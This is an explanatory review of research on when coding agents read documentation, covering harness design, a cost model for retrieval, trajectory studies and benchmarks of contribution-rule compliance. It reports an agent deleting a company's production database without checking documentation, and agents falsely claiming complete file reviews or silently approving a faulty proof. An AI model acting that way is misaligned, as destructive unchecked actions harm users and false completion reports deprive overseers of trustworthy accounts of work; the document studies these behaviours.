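# Teaching coding agents when to read documentation before acting

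## What does a coding agent need to know before it acts, and where can it look?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code until a task is done. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features and prepare changes for review. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agent's stored knowledge is whatever the model retains from training. It has to get everything else during the task through retrieval, such as searching, opening a file or calling a documentation tool.

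A coding agent can work quickly from what its model learned in training, which covers a great deal of programming. That knowledge fails where a project has its own rules or a library changed after training ended. Agents then often write plausible code from memory even though the answer is in a file they could have opened. The two broad remedies are forced retrieval, where the agent reads in every case or cannot take its next step until it has read something, and adaptive retrieval, where it reads only when a rule calls for it or the model judges that it will help. Adaptive retrieval uses less compute if the decisions about when to read are good, so a lot depends on how good they are and whether training can improve them.

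### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles a request. The software around the model adds the user's request to a longer text, the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. The model can reply with a message for the user, which ends the run, or with a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as print a file. After a tool call, the software carries out the action, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a bug fix in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, opens them, edits them and runs the tests again.

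The software around the model is the harness. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, isolated environments for running code, memory, permission limits and the loop among the harness's parts. The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A file the agent read ten steps ago affects the current step only because the harness sends the text again. The text the model receives at a given step is its context, and the context window is the most text it can handle in one call. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost when this happens, so an agent may no longer have a rule it read earlier.

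Harnesses also record an agent's trajectory, which is the sequence of its actions and the responses to them. Claude Code writes the trajectory to a plain text file on the user's machine. Researchers use trajectories to find out whether and when an agent opened a given document, which is rarely clear from the finished code.

### What the agent starts with, and what it has to open

A coding agent starts with only a few things in its context. For Codex, Bolin lists general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without permission, any instructions from the user or the project, a note giving the current directory, and the request itself. Claude Code also loads notes from earlier sessions, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Neither list includes the project's source code, which, like everything else, stays out of the context until something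 loads it.

| Where to look | What it can settle | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests | What the program does now | The agent searches, opens files and runs the tests |
| Library documentation | Which functions and options the installed version has | The agent opens a local copy, calls a documentation tool or searches the web |
| Contribution guide | How the project wants changes written, tested and described | The agent opens the file or the project's web page |
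| Instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | Rules and commands for every task in the project | The harness loads it at the start |
| Skill | How to carry out one kind of task | The harness loads the name and description; the agent opens the rest |
| The web | Recent changes, error messages, public discussion | A search tool returns text |
| A person | Intentions and decisions that nobody recorded | The agent asks and waits for an answer |

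The instruction file is the only one of these that the agent doesn't have to decide to read, but it takes up room in every context, even when none of it applies. Skills avoid this by letting the model choose what to load. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder with one main file and any number of others. The model sees the skill's name and description, opens the main file if it judges the skill relevant, and can then open the others. For instance, Anthropic's PDF skill keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, which the agent needs only when it has a form to fill in.

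So the agent has to choose a procedure before reading it. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for measuring how often agents open the skills available to them, gives the hypothetical example of a job that calls for four skills. If the agent opens each with a probability of 0.6, and the four decisions are independent, it opens all four about 13% of the time. In actual tests by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, the agent never opened the relevant skill in 56% of cases (*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*).

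Vercel ran that test because Next.js 16 introduced functions that were not in the training data of models at the time, so agents wrote incorrect code or fell back on older patterns. Models can also suggest functions that are missing from a project's older version. An agent needs the documentation for the installed version, and a general web search may well return documentation for a different one.

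Stored knowledge is a poor guide to a project's contribution rules, even when it is up to date, because the rules differ so much between projects. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, extracted 823 checkable rules from the documentation of 12 open-source Python projects. Only 12 of the rules resembled a rule in another project, and some contradict each other. For example, of the web frameworks Django and Flask, Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask forbids one.

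In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real working sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent read, searched, wrote or edited documentation. Instruction files made up 35.4% of these and the agents' own working notes 25.1%. API references, which many documentation tools are built to produce, made up 1.3%. The 1.3% probably understates how much agents use API references, because the method counted files in the project and missed pages read on the web. It also missed instruction files that the harness loaded at the start.

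### Noticing, finding and applying

An agent that decides for itself when to read documentation has to notice that it lacks information, find it, and apply it, and it can fail at any of these steps. Dang and colleagues gave agents built on four 2026 models the address of a project's rules and told them to look there before starting. Only 28.9% of the runs tried to fetch the documents. Only 12.6% obtained any of the text, partly because the harness cut long output short and partly because agents mishandled the response. When the researchers put the rules in a local file instead, 91.6% of the runs opened it, but the runs still broke about a third of the rules that applied to them.

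Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. Better search does not help an agent that never searches, and a harness that makes an agent open a file does not make it follow the contents. The other two steps depend on noticing, since an agent that has not noticed a gap has no reason to take them. The 28.9% is a generous measure of noticing because these agents were explicitly told to look, and most tasks do not include that instruction.

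How easily an agent notices that it lacks information depends on what is missing. An unstated rule is a written requirement that applies to a task but isn't mentioned in it. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates. Jinja's contribution guide requires a changelog entry with every code change. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of Jinja's functions, wrote tests for it, updated the documentation inside the code and passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't add a changelog entry, a requirement it could have found by opening one file.

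An undocumented constraint is a requirement that nobody wrote down anywhere the agent can look. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to write a function that sets up a search engine and the language model behind it. Other parts of the program find that model through a shared router, so the function also has to register it there, but no file states this. The agent left out the registration, and its function ran without error but failed every test. Its trajectory contains no attempt to look for the missing requirement and no sign that the agent noticed it was missing something.

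Reading more code helps only a little in such cases. Jiang and colleagues tested an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 on a benchmark of specialised projects, where it solved 19.1% of the tasks. When they gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depends on, it solved roughly 23%.

Some undocumented constraints do leave traces in the code. He and colleagues give an example from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units that language models process. An existing function repairs a certain kind of malformed text before passing it on. An agent added a second route to the same code but left out the repair, although it could have inferred the need for it from the existing function. Stronger models should get better at such inferences. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) describes a limit, however. Skill in reading code cannot recover decisions that left no trace,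 such as why a retry is capped where it is, or which team owns a field and what unit the field is in.

An agent can get some facts only by asking a person. One developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that he had to ask colleagues why code was written as it was, and that the model had no way to do so. Some teams in the same study set their agents to pause when knowledge was missing, so that a developer could find whoever had it. Claude Code has a tool for asking its user questions, though the user may not know the answer. Asking about everything isn't a solution either. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the agent has incomplete records and a person holds the missing facts. Only some of these facts would change the agent's plan. A program computes how much each one matters to the plan, so an agent scores well by finding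 the few important ones.

### When is reading worth its cost?

The same weighing applies to documents. Reading takes time and fills the context, and sometimes it misleads. Whether one particular reading is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent is right without reading
- *q*, the chance that reading fixes an error
- *h*, the chance that reading spoils a right answer
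- *L*, the cost of a mistake
- *c*, the cost of reading

Without reading, the agent is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so mistakes cost it (1 − *p*)*L* on average. With reading, it can be wrong in two ways. Either it was wrong before and the document did not help, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), or it was right and the document misled it, which has probability *ph*. The difference between the two expected costs, less the cost of reading, is what the reading is worth:

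(1 − *p*)*qL* − *phL* − *c*

In an invented example, an agent is about to call a library function whose options may have changed. Opening the manual page takes half a minute, and a developer needs 20 minutes to find and repair a wrong call. Reading the page corrects a wrong call 95% of the time and makes a right call wrong 2% of the time, perhaps because the page describes another version. So *q* = 0.95, *h* = 0.02, and, in minutes, *L* = 20 and *c* = 0.5.

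If the agent is right 90% of the time without the page, reading it saves 1.9 minutes of mistakes on average, adds 0.36 minutes of new ones and takes 0.5 minutes, for a net gain of 1.04 minutes. If the agent is right 99% of the time, reading saves only 0.19 minutes of mistakes and loses about 0.71 minutes overall. Reading breaks even when *p*, the agent's chance of being right without the page, is about 0.954. A harness that made the agent read before each of a hundred decisions at 99% accuracy would waste about 71 minutes, which is the simplest argument against forced retrieval.

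If the agent puts *p* at 0.99 when the truth is 0.6, it calculates that reading would lose 0.71 minutes, so it skips the page. But reading would have saved 6.86 minutes on average. If it puts *p* at 0.6 when the truth is 0.99, it reads the page needlessly and loses only 0.71 minutes on average. With these numbers, overconfidence wastes nearly ten times as much time as equally large underconfidence.

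A developer could set rough values of *q*, *h*, *L* and *c* in advance for a kind of document and a kind of action. The value of *p* changes with each decision, and estimating it is the main difficulty. The evidence suggests that agents do this poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes across several files. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each result and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

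Those models are no longer the newest, but later work has similar results. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) found that agents on long, specialised tasks were overconfident on average. More reasoning made almost no difference, but more information improved their estimates of success. All of these figures concern success at a whole task, and a single question, such as whether an option still exists, may be easier to judge.

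In one case that Kaddour and colleagues describe, the task was to expose a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. An agent that had seen the code but no attempted solution estimated a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was having to know the exact name of an internal setting without an outside reference. Another agent, which saw a finished and plausible patch, estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The first agent had identified what it needed to look up without seeing any solution.

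Rescaling a model's stated confidence can fix part of the problem. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study a rule much like the formula above for models answering factual questions. The model should retrieve when its accuracy with retrieval, discounted for the cost, is at least its accuracy without retrieval. They asked the model how confident it was, then rescaled its confidence using questions where they already knew whether it had been right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.618 to 0.029. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling also works on coding tasks, where it cut the same kind of gap to 0.01 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

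Rescaling corrects the average, but adaptive retrieval needs estimates that distinguish one case from another. If every decision gets the same *p*, the formula gives the same answer whenever the costs are the same, and the agent might as well follow a fixed policy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports fairly encouraging results, with confidence scores that ran too high but were still useful for ranking. On Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, the ranking was weak. Given one task that a model solved and one that it failed, the model's estimate before starting was higher for the solved task 53% to 64% of the time across the three models, compared with 50% by chance.

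The formula favours reading more strongly when an action cannot be undone, because that raises *L*. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but according to Anthropic it cannot do the same for databases and other remote systems. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent's account, in which it said it had guessed at the command's effect and had not read Railway's documentation. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but not reading the documentation plausibly contributed. Railway later recovered the data, according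 to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

In the invented example, an agent that is right 97% of the time loses about 0.3 minutes by reading when a mistake wastes 20 minutes, but gains about 5 minutes when a mistake wastes ten hours. However, *L* also multiplies the harm that a bad document does. Above *p* = *q*/(*q* + *h*), about 0.98 here, the page is more likely to mislead the agent than to correct it, so a larger *L* makes reading it a worse choice. An agent in that position needs a more reliable source, which may have to be a person if the command is destructive.

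## Do agents read before they edit, and do those that read more succeed more?

Some coding agents search a project and open several files before they change anything, while others start editing at once. This depends mostly on the model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the public trajectories of ten agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Six of the agents ran in the same harness, SWE-agent, and attempted about 300 tasks each, so the differences between them come mainly from the model.

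| Model in SWE-agent | Runs with at least two searches or file reads before the first edit | Runs with none before the first edit | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 19% | 73% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 75% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 70% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36% | 54% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 97% | 0% | 50.7% |
| Claude 4 | 100% | 0% | 59.0% |

The same pattern appears in a larger group of agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, which combined eight harnesses with 14 models. Each agent ran once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench checked by human annotators, though a few runs timed out or crashed. The agents resolved between 15.1% and 79.2% of the tasks.

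Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks (correlation +0.68). On average, the weakest agent made its first edit at step 0, while an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 made its first at step 9.4. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps patching code tended to resolve fewer tasks (−0.78). Those that spent more of the run on testing tended to resolve more (+0.50), although one agent running the Doubao model resolved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

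In one example, two agents each took 32 steps on the same bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The one running Kimi K2 browsed the code first, then went through a series of failed patches and eventually got a passing test. The one running GPT-4 patched in its first step and then alternated between patches and errors until the end.

### Is it the reading or the model?

The correlations describe successful agents well, but they don't show that reading made them successful. There are only 19 data points, one per agent, and the agents that waited longest before editing tended to run newer and stronger models. A model that is better at programming may both look around more before editing and write better patches, which would produce the same correlations even if looking around didn't help.

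Mehtiyev and Assunção have evidence that the model drives both how much an agent reads before editing and how often it succeeds. Within SWE-agent, changing the model changed the resolve rate by as much as 51.5 percentage points, while changing the harness around Claude 4 Sonnet changed it by 3.8 points. Two agents with the same model in different harnesses got the same result on 71% to 93% of the tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for two agents with the same harness and different models.

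Each agent's habits also barely changed from task to task. The researchers plotted six agents' behavior against the number of lines in the correct patch, and the curves were nearly flat. Claude 3 Opus edited immediately on both simple and complicated tasks, and an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness waited until about step 9.5 on both. This is discouraging for adaptive retrieval, since an agent that decided case by case when to read should presumably read more before a complicated change. However, patch size is a crude measure of how much an agent needs to know. A one-line change can depend on a rule in a manual, so these agents may have adapted to something the plots don't measure.

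The same study shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Earlier researchers had found that failed runs are longer than successful ones, and this held for all 19 agents, with failures 14.0% to 111.9% longer. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same task, the result reversed. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

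Both results can be true at once, as an invented example with two agents and three tasks shows:

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 20 steps, solved | 40 steps, solved | 60 steps, failed |
| Weaker agent | 15 steps, solved | 30 steps, failed | 45 steps, failed |

Both agents take more steps when they fail, because they fail on harder tasks. The stronger agent averages 30 steps when it succeeds and 60 when it fails, while the weaker agent averages 15 and 37.5. But on the medium task, the only one where their results differ, the successful run is longer because the stronger agent takes more steps on every task. Length has no effect on success in the example.

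The amount an agent reads is hard to interpret for the same reason. An agent may read more on some tasks because they are harder, and one agent may read more than another because its model is stronger. Oderinwale reports that for every model, opening more files is associated with failure past some point, though the accompanying plot counts files changed. Whichever was measured, task difficulty is the likely explanation, so the result doesn't show that those agents should have stopped reading sooner.

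A fairer test compares the same model in different harnesses. The Agentless harness takes the model through a set sequence of finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch. In Agentless, Claude 3.5 searched or read at least twice before the first edit in every run, and its resolve rate was 40.7%, compared with 23.9% in SWE-agent. On 289 shared tasks, Agentless alone solved 63 and SWE-agent alone solved 15.

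Mehtiyev and Assunção made a similar comparison between SWE-agent, which has a prompt of about 350 characters, and OpenHands, which has a 5,602-character prompt that sets out a workflow starting with exploration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 33.6% of tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands. For Claude 4 Sonnet, which was already reading first, the figures were 66.6% and 70.4%. These comparisons are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a weaker model gains from a harness that makes it explore first and a stronger one needs this less. The harnesses also differ in their tools and their approach to testing, so the gains can't all be attributed to reading.

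All of these models are old by now. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, studied 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent configurations, including models from 2026. They picked out 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and had resolve rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly in the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring and reading, or the number of test runs, so equally successful agents can work quite differently. Newer models also do not always take more steps to look around. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions per task, compared with 24.4 for GPT-5.4, and both spent about 30% of them reading files. Fewer actions need not mean less text read, though, because one command can print several files.

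Badertdinov and Golubev also got an unchanged model to read more by raising its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code took 31.3 actions at the lowest setting and 54.4 at the highest they tested, and 12.7 of the extra actions were for exploring and reading. But higher effort also increases thinking and checking, so even if the resolve rate rose, we could not tell how much of the gain came from reading.

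Agents can also find the right code and still fail. None of the 19 agents solved any of 12 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each needed a change of ten lines or fewer in one file. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agent's attempts and found that it had located the right file all 12 times and edited it ten times. In ten cases it misjudged where to change the code or how much of it to change. For example, one bug made the plotting library Matplotlib double a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it. The agent changed four files that deal with displays, but the fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure.

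### Which documents agents open

These trajectory studies count opening any file as reading, and most of what they capture is source code. Gao and Chen looked specifically at documentation, in sessions that developers had chosen to share. Documentation accounted for 3.2% of the 94,813 events they extracted, and 43.3% of the sessions had no documentation events.

Agents did most of their reading after they started writing. Only 15.2% of the documentation events came before the agent's first write. That figure understates preparation, since nearly half of the events were documentation writes, which cannot come before the first write. But even if all the early events were reads or searches, they would make up only about 29% of the reads and searches in the sample.

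API references made up 1.3% of all documentation events but 2.3% of the reads and searches. Contribution guides appeared in one of the 3,033 events. Some of these projects may not have a contribution guide, or may repeat its rules in an instruction file, but a single event suggests that agents rarely look for one unprompted. The agents that Dang and colleagues tested usually did open a local file of project rules, but their instructions pointed to it.

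Gao and Chen classed 70.2% of the documentation events as self-initiated, 20.4% as following a user's instruction and 7.5% as following a failure. For reads and searches alone, the self-initiated share was 62.5% and the failure share 9.7%. They based these labels on the four preceding events, so a read prompted by something earlier would probably be labeled self-initiated. The same applies to a read ordered by an instruction file, if the harness had loaded the file at the start. The 70.2% is therefore weak evidence that agents notice gaps in their knowledge.

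After a failed test, a failed build or a tool error, agents read documentation first in 5.4% of 2,034 cases, read code first in 31.0% and tried the same thing again in 19.9%. Reading documentation was followed by a fix in 7 of the 11 cases with a visible outcome, compared with 39 of 159 for reading code, but 11 cases are too few to rank the two.

It is less clear whether agents are more likely to edit code after reading. Gao and Chen compared the three-event window after each read or search with other windows in the same sessions. Agents edited code in 23.2% of the windows after reading and 22.1% of the others, a ratio of 1.05, which is indistinguishable from no difference. After adjusting for the stage of the work, position in the session, session length and agent type, they found that the odds of an edit were 1.33 times as high after reading, with a 95% interval from 1.09 to 1.62. Agents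 may read at points where editing is less common anyway, which would hide a link in the raw figures. Gao and Chen leave the question open, which seems right because the answer depends on the method.

Agents ran a test in 0.5% of the windows after reading and 2.2% of the others, and the odds were still lower after adjustment, at 0.39 times those in the other windows. Each window covers only three events, so this difference doesn't establish that documentation makes agents careless. Agents followed a read of one document with a read of another 27% of the time, and an agent that reads, thinks, edits and then tests runs the test after the window has ended.

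Besides web pages and preloaded instruction files, the study leaves out explanations in the source code, which may be where agents get much of their information about functions. It also does not record whether the finished code was correct, so it cannot show whether sessions with more reading went better.

### When the task is to read

An agent may also skip reading that its user has explicitly asked for. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which gives an agent 100 to 519 files to review and asks for a one-page report. The five tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers ran 12 models from 2026 on each task 20 times, for a total of 1,140 runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks). Every set of files fit within the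 context windows of all eight commercial models.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of its runs, the highest rate, compared with 18% for Grok 4.6 and none of the 40 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Of the incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with a false claim that the review was complete, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. A language model classified the reports and gave 91.1% of them the same label in all eight repeats. The labels depend only on whether the agent's report matched its trajectory, not on whether it meant to mislead anyone.

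The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened everything. Part of this gap may come from the mix of tasks, since some defects were harder to spot and the proportion of incomplete runs varied by task. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others.

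Smyth and colleagues then ran an experiment on six of the models, either requiring or forbidding the use of subagents, which are copies of the agent that each do part of the work. Requiring subagents raised the average share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. This is stronger evidence that reading helps than any correlation across agents, because the model and the task stayed the same. However, some of the gain may come from the subagents' extra computation and fresh contexts, and reviews are an unusually favourable case because the defects were planted in the files. Among reviews that were still incomplete, the share that failed to disclose this rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

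The rates probably don't carry over to everyday work. The researchers developed the tasks largely by testing them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Still, an agent's statement that it has checked the contribution guide is poor evidence that it did, and a harness can check the trajectory to see whether it did.

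### Does the plan come before the reading?

Agents failed to report some of the planted defects even after reading them. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form without mentioning the change. The researchers suggest that the model was reconstructing an argument it already knew instead of checking the one it was given, though they do not regard this as established.

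Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026), by the developer advocate Garry Trinder, argues more broadly that an agent forms a plan from its stored knowledge as soon as it receives a task. The agent may never open documentation it thinks it already knows, and it reads other pages with the plan in place. According to Trinder, a page that only offers a better option won't change the agent's course, so the page has to state that the plan will fail.

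The evidence comes from one task, upgrading a project built with Microsoft's SharePoint Framework. Agents tended to change only the version numbers in package.json. The upgrade also requires changes to other files, and going from version 1.21.1 to 1.22.2 takes three upgrades in sequence. A Microsoft command-line tool does all of this with one command. When the documentation recommended the tool in a tip, one run in five used it. Trinder's team then added a warning that "manually updating package.json alone will result in build failures", and all five runs used the tool.

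If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The true figure is higher because the team tried other wordings before arriving at the warning. Trinder does not name the model, and the result comes from only one task.

The bigger problem is that the result doesn't show when the agent formed its plan. Unlike the tip, the warning mentioned that the manual method breaks the build. That would give even an agent that had no plan before reading more reason to choose the tool. To test the claim directly, a researcher could record the agent's intended approach before and after it opens the page, or show the same page to some agents before they receive the task and to others after.

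The trajectory studies don't settle it either, because a list of actions doesn't show when an agent decided on its approach. An agent that edits at step 0 is certainly working from stored knowledge and the task description, but one that opens five files first may have decided on its approach before opening any of them.

Whatever the mechanism, the wording of a page affects how much an agent gains from reading it. If using the tool counts as a fix, then *q*, the chance that reading fixes an error, was about 0.2 with the tip and close to 1 once the page had the warning. Even an agent that decided perfectly when to read would have gained little from the page with the tip.

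## Do agents find rules that the task does not mention?

A patch can pass every test and still break a project's written rules, like the Jinja patch that lacked a changelog entry. Dang and colleagues show another case in Django, whose documentation tells contributors to use the assertIs method when a test checks for true or false. The agent's patch used assertTrue instead and passed the full test suite. The resolve rate doesn't capture such errors, and a trajectory doesn't show which rules applied to the agent's work. To learn whether agents find and follow rules that the task doesn't mention, researchers have to check each rule separately.

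In October 2026, Dang and colleagues released SWE-CC, a benchmark built from their 823 project rules. It tests whether agents find rules that the task does not mention, and it also records whether the text of the rules reached the model.

### From a sentence in a guide to an automatic check

The researchers collected each project's contributor documentation, instruction files and templates for pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting). Claude Opus 5 split these documents into 1,759 rules and recorded when each one applies and what it requires. A coding run leaves usable evidence about 989 of them, of which 823 were requirements and 166 were only recommendations. The model then wrote a short program to check each requirement and tested it on invented examples, usually one that obeys the rule, one that breaks it and one to which it doesn't apply.

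The documentation for SymPy, an algebra library, includes a rule for the message attached to each commit (a saved set of changes): "Keep the first line 71 characters or less." A program checks the length of the first line for every commit the agent makes during a run. If the agent makes no commits, the rule doesn't count towards its compliance rate, which is the share of applicable rules that it obeyed. The grading doesn't use a language model, so the same run always gets the same verdict.

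Most rules are harder to check. Under Django's rules, the first line of a commit message should be in the past tense, but no simple test can determine English tense. The program accepts a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, and its results matched a reader's judgments on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. Some other checks are cruder. Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, requires contributors to add any function they are phasing out to a list in its API reference, but the program only checks that the agent edited the list, not that it added the right name.

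Of the 823 checks, 529 (64%) approximate their rule. Two engineers reviewed a sample of 150 checks, and their estimated acceptance rate, adjusted for the mix of projects, was 87.2%. So roughly one check in eight is probably faulty, usually because it applies a rule too widely.

### Telling agents where the rules are

Dang and colleagues adapted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified so that the agent had to fix the bug, update tests and documentation where needed, commit the changes and write a pull request description. They ran every task in two settings. The link setting gave the agent the web address of the project's guidelines, and the file setting gave it a local file of the extracted rules. In both settings, they instructed the agent to read these before starting. With four models and two harnesses, this came to 8,000 runs.

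| Model and harness | Link: tried to fetch rules | Link: obtained any text | Link: compliance rate | File: opened it | File: compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mini-SWE-agent | 50.0% | 13.2% | 51.8% | 100% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 75.6% | 43.2% | 55.3% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 10.0% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenHands | 2.8% | 1.0% | 56.3% | 98.6% | 66.8% |
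| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 34.8% | 10.6% | 61.3% | 100% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 51.0% | 31.6% | 63.8% | 100% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 3.6% | 0.2% | 55.9% | 42.6% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenHands | 3.6% | 0.6% | 57.2% | 91.4% | 62.4% |

Averaged across models, 28.9% of runs in the link setting tried to fetch the rules, but the rate varied widely. Kimi K2.5 almost never tried, even with a direct instruction, while GPT-5.6 Luna tried in three quarters of its OpenHands runs.

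Truncated output and mishandled responses spoiled more than half of the attempts. The researchers exempted the local file from mini-SWE-agent's limit on output length, so agents given the file avoided that limit as well as the search. An agent with a better tool for reading web pages would probably have obtained the text more often.

Most runs in the file setting opened the file, but the average compliance rate rose by only 8.75 points, from about 57% to about 66%, which means about a fifth fewer violations. The resolve rate barely changed, falling by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.8 in OpenHands. So the file largely solved the problem of finding the rules, but agents still often failed to apply them.

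The gain may be somewhat larger than 8.75 points. On the 294 checks that determine exactly whether a rule was followed, it averages about 12.7 points across the eight combinations. The compliance rate can also be higher for agents that do less. In Dang and colleagues' example, a one-line commit with no description triggers six rules and follows them all, while a fuller submission triggers 24 and follows 23. Agents that had the file did slightly more work that the rules cover, which may have reduced their measured gain. Neither point changes the overall result, since even the best combination broke almost 29% of the rules that applied.

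None of the four models was the strongest available at the time, and a stronger one might look for rules more often or follow more of those it reads. GPT-5.6 Luna may also have been working below its usual level. Its share of resolved tasks was 14.4 points lower than in a public test by the evaluation company Vals AI, which used the same model and harness but connected the model differently. Because every task is a bug fix, 304 of the rules never applied in any run, including most of those on retiring old functions.

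### Obeying a rule without having read it

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never saw the rules in the link setting, but it obeyed slightly more of them than GPT-5.6 Luna, which looked far more often. Agents follow many rules by habit. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate habit from obedience. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and used runs without a given rule and their own judgement to label what models do by default. Every model's compliance rate was 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that went against its defaults than it was overall. These tests supplied the rules, so the difference is probably larger when the agent hasn't seen the rule.

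The results for different kinds of rule in SWE-CC fit this explanation. In OpenHands, agents in the link setting already followed 84.2% of the rules on language and framework style, and the local file raised this only to 85.9%. These rules mostly describe ordinary good Python, which the models learned in training. Commit rules are more arbitrary, and the local file raised compliance with them from 63.4% to 90.1%. Reading therefore helps most where projects differ from one another, so an agent could skip much of a style guide but should look up the project's commit rules.

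Rules about AI assistance had the lowest compliance, again in OpenHands, at 20.6% in the link setting and 30.7% with the file. Many projects ask contributors to disclose which AI tools they used. Most of the rules in this category went unmet even though OpenHands's standard instructions already ask the agent to disclose AI involvement in anything it posts for people to read. Some of the low score comes from the benchmark itself, because 18 of its checks, most of them in this category, require something an agent working alone can't honestly do, such as certifying that a person has read and understood the change.

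### Missing a rule that is in plain view

Agents also miss requirements that the task itself states. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 358 coding tasks that each stated about eight engineering requirements, such as reproducing a bug before patching it or leaving a public interface unchanged. The best of 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called Cline, met 70.1% of the individual requirements but met all of a task's requirements in only 19.0% of tasks.

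To find out why, Zhu and colleagues had a language model label 20,726 misses by seven other models, each running in two harnesses.

| Label | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| Not perceived | 38.2% |
| Noticed but given low priority | 21.9% |
| Partly followed | 14.5% |
| Misunderstood | 13.3% |
| Interference from the harness | 6.9% |
| Beyond the model's ability | 5.2% |

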